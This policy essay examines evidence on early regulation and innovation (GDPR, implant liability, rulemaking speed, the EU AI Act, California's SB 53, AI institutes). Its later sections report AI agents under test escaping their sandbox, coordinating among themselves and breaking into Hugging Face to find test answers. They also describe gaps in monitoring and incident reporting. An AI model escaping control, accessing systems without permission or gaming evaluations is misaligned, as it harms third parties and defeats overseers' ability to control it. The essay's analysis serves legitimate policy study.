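The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million within a year. Developers also launched 47.2% fewer new apps. Janßen and colleagues attribute both changes to the GDPR.

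The apps that were never launched probably mattered more than the ones that disappeared, most of which had few users. The number of new apps that became popular, with 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year, fell nearly as much as the number of launches. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. If they could, they would have responded to higher costs by dropping the unpromising ones, and users would hardly have noticed. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the drop in launches would reduce app use by 30.6% and the benefit to consumers by 32%.

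Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the paper had largely measured a clean-up by Google. In December 2017 Google announced new technical requirements for apps, then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in its app store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, and about half a million more by the end of April. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

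This criticism seems right about the apps that disappeared. It is weaker on the new ones, because launches in Apple's store also fell by about half, which a clean-up at Google can't explain. But something else that affected both stores could. Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected apps for comparison, since the GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. They also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR therefore probably discouraged new apps, but nobody can say how much of the 47.2% fall it caused.

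Janßen and colleagues' estimate also leaves out the value of the extra privacy the GDPR was meant to provide. Apps became less intrusive after the law took effect, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

### Medical implants and the risk of lawsuits

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Many patients sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Suppliers of silicone soon faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Implants were a small part of these suppliers' business, so a growing number of them stopped selling to implant makers. This hurt makers of heart valves and other devices not involved in the lawsuits.

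Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that changed patenting equally in both groups. They found that implant patents fell 36% below the level they would have reached by growing at the same rate as the other patents (Gans cites the published version's figure of 35%). For example, the gap would be 36% if implant patents fell from 100 to 70 while the others rose from 100 to 110. Implant patents by US firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere.

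This design is more convincing than the app study's because it has a comparison group, and the two groups followed similar trends before 1990. But it measures the effects of liability, which Gans ranked best among ways to deal with a harmful technology. Liability can evidently discourage useful products when it falls on a supplier that did not design them and can easily leave the market. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI, where many innovators are small start-ups that depend on large suppliers. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose model might refuse to sell it to medical start-ups.

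Liability doesn't always have this effect. Two earlier large studies found that companies facing more liability risk spent more on research or took out more patents, perhaps because liability also rewards safer designs. The result can also depend on what researchers count. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined data on lawsuits with data on new products from leading medical device firms. Sued firms launched fewer new products, and so did other firms in the same product category, but patenting didn't slow down.

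In 1998, Congress protected most material suppliers from implant lawsuits, and implant patenting recovered four or five years later. The episode lasted 12 or 13 years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't account for any injuries that greater caution prevented.

### The first medical device of its kind

A company with a new type of product may have to wait while the regulator works out how to judge it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, measured this delay for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first device of a kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than later ones, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

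Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, where the first of a kind had an advantage, so regulators don't inevitably penalise novelty. The delays for devices also had little to do with how new the technology was. They shortened when the regulator published objective guidelines, which suggests that much of the problem was uncertainty about what the regulator wanted.

Stern (2013) pointed out that an early version of this work covered only devices that won approval and stayed on the market. The comparison therefore can't show how many companies were deterred from applying, or how many dangerous devices a longer review kept from patients.

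Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the EU with those in the United States, which required more testing before a device went on sale. Testing delays new products and makes them more expensive, but the data suggest that the additional American testing gave doctors and patients valuable information.

Strict approval may be worth much less for familiar products. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarises a 2023 study by the economist Parker Rogers, which found that innovation increased and products became safer after the US regulator relaxed its requirements for established types of device. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that generally favours deregulation, but the finding is compatible with Grennan and Town's. Both results would make sense if people learn most from testing when a product is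 new. A sensible regulator would then start with strict tests, but would have to follow through on relaxing them later.

### What is known about AI rules

Direct evidence on AI rules is still thin, so much of the debate relies on the GDPR. The US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) covers venture capital deals between 2014 and 2020. After the GDPR took effect, US investors went from about 200 deals a month in US companies to about 350, while their deals in EU companies fell from about 80 a month to 50. Both figures are for US investors, so a general shortage of American capital can't explain the difference. But EU investors made fewer deals on both sides of the Atlantic, which a handicap affecting only European companies wouldn't explain. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* describes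 the research on the GDPR as mixed, and says simple comparisons between Europe and the United States are misleading because Europe has smaller venture capital markets and more fragmented laws.

An October 2025 survey asked about AI more directly. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* says that a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mainly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had not. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so some of these changes were probably responses to older laws such as the GDPR. The survey also can't show whether the affected features were useful or dangerous, and therefore whether the rules were good or badly written.

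These findings support part of the claim that early rules are costly. Demanding or unclear obligations can greatly reduce the number of new products, at least in established markets. No study here measures a rule that came before its industry, but the app study gives a reason to expect a larger effect in that case. When nobody can predict which products will succeed, a rule that discourages half of them also discourages about half of the future successes, and success is probably hardest to predict when a technology is young. The effect could also be smaller, because companies that start after a rule exists don't have to rebuild old products to comply.

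The evidence is much less informative about a light duty on a few large companies. In the survey of German app developers, 85% complained of administrative burdens and 36% said they didn't know enough about the law's details. A small developer may give up on an app for those reasons, but a company that spends billions of dollars training models is very unlikely to abandon a model because it has to file a safety report.

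### How quickly US agencies make rules

A costly rule does less damage if officials can correct it quickly. In the United States, an agency must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and then issue a final version to make or change a rule. Many legal scholars think that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many demands to this process since about the 1970s that agencies can no longer make the rules they need in a reasonable time. They call this problem *ossification*. If they are right, ossification supports the objection that early rules become entrenched.

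Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected all 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior made through this process between 1950 and 1990, on subjects such as national parks and endangered species. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in, and found little sign that the department had stopped making rules. Its annual output rose by more than half, and it completed about 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before.

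The process did slow down. In the earlier period, the department finished about 90% of its successful proposals within a year. In the later period, it finished only about 65% within a year and took roughly two years to reach 90%. Even so, fewer than 1% of rules across both periods took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee suggest that some of the delay may have been worthwhile, because officials had begun to explain their decisions. The average National Park Service rule grew from 849 words to 4,014, largely because the agency now answered the public's comments.

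Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found that they could issue many rules fairly quickly. A review of this debate, published in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, lists older studies that point the same way. One looked at 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules and found hardly any connection between White House review and how long a rule took.

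Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objects that the Interior study times rules only from the published proposal. Agencies do much of the work before then, since a court may reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposal. In a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, the stage before the proposal took four years on average, and the stage after it took one and a half. Pierce also argues that counting every rule hides the problem, because most rules are minor, and he accepts that agencies can make those quickly. Ossification affects controversial and expensive rules, of which there are only about a hundred a year.

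Pierce goes too far when he applies the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of its rules really took six to eight years. By his own account, most rules are simpler than the EPA's, and nobody had systematically measured how long important rules take. But his main point is persuasive and compatible with what Yackee and Yackee found. Agencies can make routine rules in a year or two, while a major, disputed rule may take more than five. A rule about the most advanced AI models would almost certainly be disputed.

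### How often agencies revise their rules

Thomas McGarity, whose 1992 article made the ossification argument famous, later co-wrote a study showing how often agencies change their existing rules. That study, *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017), traced what happened to 183 rules from the mid-1970s onwards. The rules came from the EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

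| Rules | Number studied | Revised at least once |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, toxic air pollution | 81 | 67 (83%) |
| EPA, chemical testing | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| OSHA, workplace safety | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| FCC, broadcasting | 41 | 23 (56%) |

The agencies revised 73% of the rules and made 462 revisions, or about two and a half for each original rule. These figures show that agencies often revise their rules, but not that they correct their most serious mistakes. Many revisions were small, and agencies can make minor, uncontroversial changes without asking for comments. Others were substantial. For example, OSHA made 189 changes to one rule over the years, and the revisions filled 361 pages.

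The sample covers only four programmes, and Wagner and colleagues deliberately chose agencies that work in different ways. Counting revisions also can't show how long a mistake lasted or whether a change improved the rule.

Companies and other groups affected by a rule prompted many of the revisions by complaining or filing petitions. Biologists, for example, pushed to relax the gene-splicing guidelines. This may lead agencies to correct rules that are too strict sooner than rules that are too weak, because companies know what a rule costs them, while the public often doesn't know that a rule is failing to protect them.

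Many details of early rules can therefore be corrected later, but correction is much less reliable for the basic design of a disputed rule. The EPA's rules on toxic air pollution took five and a half years on average. At that pace, officials would have time for seven attempts before a danger 40 years away, but each mistake could still burden people for years. These figures are also for agency rules, whereas a mistake in a statute may have to wait for Congress, as the implant makers found.

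### Scheduled reviews and sunset clauses

Legislators can try to force a correction by setting a date for it. A 1980 US law requires agencies to review every ten years the rules that significantly affect many small businesses, and to consider, for example, whether each rule is still needed and whether technology has changed. Every US president from Jimmy Carter until Wagner and colleagues' study had also ordered agencies to re-examine existing rules.

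These orders seem to have had little effect on the rules that Wagner and colleagues studied. They attribute most revisions to pressure from interested groups, and a required review "was rarely cited as a trigger for revision", according to a separate review in Jotwell. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from the reasons agencies gave in public. A scheduled review might prompt officials to look at a rule that they then change for another stated reason. Still, scheduled reviews appear to have little effect unless someone wants the rule changed.

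Wagner and colleagues conclude that waiting for complaints may be a more efficient way to find unnecessary burdens than reviewing every rule. The Jotwell review suggests instead that, if well-organised groups drive most revisions, a formal review of rules could help find the problems that no such group raises. For AI, that would be a reason to have people independent of the companies carry out the review.

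A sunset clause is stronger than a scheduled review, but there is much less systematic evidence on how often such clauses lead to real change. Congress gave its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons a ten-year limit and let it expire in 2004. But when 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were about to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse only in 2020. A sunset clause requires legislators to decide again, but in both cases politics seems to have mattered more than evidence about whether the law had worked.

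### The missing measurements of regulatory capacity

Researchers can count patents and apps fairly easily, but accidents that a well-informed official prevented are much harder to count. Indexes of AI governance mostly record laws, strategies and institutions, not whether these reduce harm. Studies of rules therefore provide little evidence of what regulatory capacity achieves, and that evidence is indirect.

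Stern's finding about guidelines is probably the most useful. Clear guidelines seem to have shortened the wait for approval without removing the requirement for it, and writing them takes people who understand the product. Some kinds of regulatory capacity may therefore make rules cheaper for companies, and the usual contrast between regulation and innovation leaves this out.

Money may also affect how much an agency can do. Yackee and Yackee found that spending fell at two of the Interior Department's main agencies after the mid-1970s, and both made fewer rules. Two others had growing budgets and made more. But Congress may have cut the first two agencies' budgets because it wanted less from them, so the pattern doesn't prove that more money leads to more rules. The number of rules also doesn't measure their quality.

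Pierce describes a much older case, a board of inspectors that Congress created in 1852, when exploding boilers were killing many steamboat passengers. The board could set standards for boilers and license their operators, and courts couldn't review its decisions. Pierce says that within five years it had taken all the steps needed to reduce the explosions. This shows how fast an expert body can work, but the board also had binding powers, so we can't tell how much its expertise alone would have achieved.

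None of these studies estimates how much harm a government prevents by testing AI models, collecting incident reports or hiring specialists. This gap matters most when the danger is distant, because the case for continuing this work for decades then depends on its present benefits, which nobody has measured.

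## What AI laws and institutes have shown so far

Since 2021, governments have passed AI laws and set up institutes to test AI models, often before anyone knew how the technology would develop. Their record is only a partial test of early action, because most officials were worried about harms they expected within a few years, such as unfair hiring software. But legislators have already had to revise one early law, and a series of incidents in 2026 tested how useful the preparation had been.

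### A law proposed before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme because their developers don't decide what people use them for.

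Legislators were still negotiating the EU's AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add duties for general-purpose models without amending an existing law. The European Commission explains that developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risks", for example because it is very capable, its developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

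Slow legislation kept the EU from adopting a law that would have been out of date within months, but it also delayed enforcement. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), more than three years after it was proposed. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce the rules for those models until August 2026.

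Before then, officials depended on companies' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its models in May 2026, when the EU was worried about the hacking abilities of the newest models. Anthropic declined to discuss its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

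The AI Office can now inspect advanced models and demand technical records, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). It began by requesting information from AI labs about their security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes that the Commission had not announced any violations. Five years after proposing the AI Act, the EU could require companies to answer its questions, which is a basic part of regulatory capacity.

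### Correction or capture

In July 2026 the EU formally amended the Act for the first time, through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes it in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) as partly a response to acknowledged problems in implementing the Act. The summary of its main changes below is based mostly on White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

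| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Duties start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | Duties start in August 2028 instead of August 2027 |
| Machinery | Leaves the full high-risk regime, with separate rules to follow |
| AI that only assists users or improves performance | No longer counts automatically as a "safety component" if its failure would endanger nobody |
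| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must support it but need not ensure it |
| Small and medium-sized companies | More of them get simpler paperwork and lower penalties |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | New bans on using AI to make them |
| AI Office | Supervises more AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms |

The postponement looks mostly like a correction. Companies were supposed to show that their high-risk systems met technical standards, but many of the standards and assessment procedures were unfinished. If the duties had started on time, companies would have had to comply without an agreed way of doing so. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Eight months is fast for EU legislation, but some companies had already spent money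 preparing for the August deadline.

Other changes are easier to explain as concessions to business. Machinery makers, small companies and firms that would rather not train their staff all got changes they had reason to want. Wagner and colleagues found the same pattern in US agencies, where affected groups prompted many of the revisions. A concession can still be sensible. For example, treating every AI feature in a machine as a safety component would have wasted effort.

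The amendments did not all favour companies, as they presumably would have if companies had simply captured the process. The bans are weak evidence against capture, because few legislators or respectable companies would defend "nudifier" apps. The AI Office's wider powers are better evidence, since they affect some of the largest technology companies, although a large company may prefer one supervisor in Brussels to 27 national ones. On balance, the Omnibus seems to have corrected a timetable that was too ambitious, with some concessions to well-organised interests. The National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a broad pause in regulation, and White & Case add that it doesn't materially reduce the work of complying.

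The EU changed the high-risk duties before anyone had tried them, whereas American biologists had worked under the original gene-splicing rules before they asked for looser ones. In December 2027, more than six and a half years after the EU's duties for hiring software were proposed, nobody will yet know whether they make hiring fairer. Legislators learned that the law was hard to implement, but they could have learned that from a much smaller set of rules.

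### California and New York ask for information

California chose a lighter law in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill doesn't prescribe any particular standards. SB 53 also lets the state's technology department advise legislators on changing which companies the law covers, but legislators would have to make the change.

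Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says this suddenly makes the office, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, an important AI regulator. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records law.

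New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" very close to Collingridge's. They would let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give government the means to check it.

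So far the law has produced little public evidence. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish an annual summary of incidents until 2027, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying."

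Checking companies' claims also requires experts who don't work for them, which is hard to arrange. One person who wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has gone to OpenAI. Collingridge's worry about fields dominated by a few people applies here, although the state also gained an expert.

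### Two institutes with very different fortunes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had announced in April with £100 million of initial funding. It published its first results from testing AI models in May 2024, about 13 months after the taskforce was announced. The American institute published its first joint test with the British one in November 2024, a year after its launch.

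| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First published tests | May 2024 | November 2024 |
| Annual budget in 2026 | About $80 million | Up to $10 million |
| Names | AI Safety Institute, then AI Security Institute from February 2025 | AI Safety Institute, then CAISI from June 2025, then CAISSI in 2026 |
| Published research in late 2026 | Continuing | Stopped |

Bullock wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had ten times the funding of its US counterpart, which is roughly right but a little high. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million (about $161 million) for the UK institute. If the government spread this over four years, the British budget would rise to about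 12 times the current American one.

Congress could narrow the gap. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed. The knowledge problem therefore applies to building capacity too, though misjudging a budget by $80 million a year does far less damage than banning the wrong technology.

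Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and has produced information that a regulator could use. For example, it found that two leading open models had the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can use these gaps to estimate how long they have before a dangerous skill spreads to models that nobody can recall. However, the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or to stop a release.

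The American centre has had a much harder time. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency had to run it as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that closer ties will bring it more money and influence.

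This history only partly supports the argument about lead time. Both governments went from an announcement to published tests in about a year, so a testing team doesn't have to take many years to build. Legal powers took much longer, at least in the EU. Capacity can also decay almost as fast as it grows. If the danger is decades away, successive governments may neglect or redirect an institute set up today before they need it.

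### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for expert agencies

For most of a century, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal for political reasons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power", as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports.

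US presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Supreme Court upheld its independence in a separate case on the same day. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) covers both rulings. If Congress creates an AI commission with binding powers, it probably won't be able to protect the commissioners from dismissal at will, as it once did for the FTC's.

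A reader replying to Bullock's essay argued that the ruling makes it very hard to build the expert staff his approach needs, leaving regulation "by threat of litigation". The ruling does make an expert agency's policy less stable, because a new president could replace its leaders on the first day, and companies might wait for that instead of complying. But the case was about commissioners, so it didn't by itself remove the employment protections of ordinary staff, who hold most of an agency's knowledge.

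The ruling didn't cause the American testing centre's troubles. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, and the president has always been able to remove its leaders. The British institute isn't independent either, since it is a directorate of a government department. So far, the two have differed in their funding and in how steady their political support has been.

Political control also has an advantage under Collingridge's criteria, because voters who dislike an agency's policy can get it changed sooner. But it makes the agency's power easier to misuse. The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* therefore strengthened the libertarian worry about giving government new tools, and gave supporters of government capacity more reason to write limits on those tools into statutes that courts can enforce.

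### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. About 1,200 AI agents found an improvised message board on which agents were exchanging information, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

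- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 5 July, OpenAI's security team opened an incident after an outage. It made some fixes, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' messages mattered.
- On 11 and 12 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
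- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- On 19 July, an OpenAI alarm flagged unusual activity. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

No government appears in this sequence of events. The victim disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI, whose models had carried it out. OpenAI had a monitoring system that could have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company had concentrated its strongest safeguards on the models it offered to customers.

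Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki in May, which neither OpenAI nor the EU's AI Office had noticed. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments went wrong.

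### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated itself with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and it let in two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. All three published their findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Five weeks from disclosure to detailed public reports is fast. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at several companies. In July it called for companies to log such cases and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This early preparation helped, though most of it happened outside government.

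Under terms set by OpenAI, the two nonprofits could examine only the 18 days of activity from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their reports therefore explained the models' behaviour much better than OpenAI's own. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't have needed to accept those conditions.

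California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does have such powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it on 16 November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The case may show what OpenAI knew in May and June, which would support Dickinson and Frazier's argument that lawsuits reveal facts. But it began four months after the break-in, and a court may take years to decide it.

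### Which legal powers applied

| Power | Did it apply to the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|
| California's duty to report incidents | No, according to the state |
| California's duty to summarise risks from internal use | Not to the break-in itself, only to any assessment the company had made of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| EU duty to report serious incidents | Doubtful, because the main model was never on the market |
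| US federal AI law | No comprehensive law exists |
| Requests from members of Congress | OpenAI was asked for key records, with little result |
| State attorney general's powers | Yes, but only after the harm |

California's reporting duty covers a short list of events. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the 2026 hack, but nobody was hurt, and a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model can also count, but only outside an evaluation. The exception presumably seemed sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately and would otherwise have to report it each time they succeeded, but the harm in 2026 began during an evaluation.

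OpenAI went public two days after its alarm, well within California's 15-day limit, but the state might have learned of the problem earlier under a broader reporting duty. If the law had covered unauthorised internet access during tests, and the 15 days had started in late May, the state would have received a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. That assumes the team that saw the activity would have recognised it as reportable, and that someone at the Office of Emergency Services would have understood the report.

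Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI's monitoring didn't extend to its riskiest tests. But Wiener is defending his own bill, and an annual audit could easily have missed one badly isolated test.

The history of SB 1047 is more awkward for people who thought the danger was distant. In 2024, eight members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", and some in the industry called them science fiction. Models escaped their developer's control less than two years after the veto. The critics can fairly answer that SB 1047 was mainly about mass deaths and crippled infrastructure, neither of which has happened. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said in 2026 that they didn't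 regret opposing the bill. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blames for the hack.

### Rules for release and harm during development

MacCarthy and Beier argue that the incidents exposed a gap in AI policy. Governments had worried about companies releasing unsafe models, but these models did their damage during research and testing, before customers could use them. The EU's AI Act has this gap because, according to The Next Web, its duties for models with systemic risk begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the duties may have applied if OpenAI had put that model on the EU market by then. OpenAI did file an EU incident report about the German wiki.

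California's legislators had partly foreseen the problem and asked companies for summaries of risks from internal use. But they relied on the companies to assess those risks, and OpenAI's own staff had not understood what they were seeing. The rule failed because nobody outside the company could check its assessment.

MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research, similar to the precautions biologists agreed on for gene splicing. They doubt that competing companies will slow down on their own. Protocols could require better isolation and continuous monitoring during dangerous tests. The protocols would also have to change often because, as MacCarthy and Beier concede, a sufficiently powerful model might escape the best isolation available today.

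A simpler measure would require companies to report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not they have released the model. Because this rule is based on the harm itself, it should last longer than one based on release. It would also produce many reports if companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the choices California must make early. Without enough experts to sort them, the state could overlook a warning it had received.

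### Where governments and companies stand in December 2026

The EU is enforcing its rules for general-purpose models while postponing most of its high-risk duties. The European Commission can request information, evaluate models, demand changes and impose penalties. Britain is spending more on expertise. Its October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits give public scientists access to scarce technology, but they also make a government laboratory depend on companies whose products may create some of the risks it studies.

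The US government relies mainly on voluntary action. In September, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply. California's November proposals would bring stricter rules. Wiener and other state legislators have called for leading companies to slow down, but Wiener doesn't ask for a complete pause, partly because anyone can already download many capable models.

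OpenAI has changed its public position the most. It opposed SB 53, then in August asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It has also asked for more money for the American testing centre. Some of this may be self-interest, since a company that must improve its own safeguards benefits if its rivals have to do the same. But OpenAI has also accepted some delay on its own, saying in late August that its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold while it tested its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged companies to pace the development of new abilities until they can control them, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for a slowdown.

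A bipartisan draft in Congress by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give the federal testing centre a legal basis and set safety provisions for the most advanced models, but it would also override many state AI laws. If the federal provisions covered only released models, Congress could repeat the EU's mistake and prevent California from correcting its own mistake.
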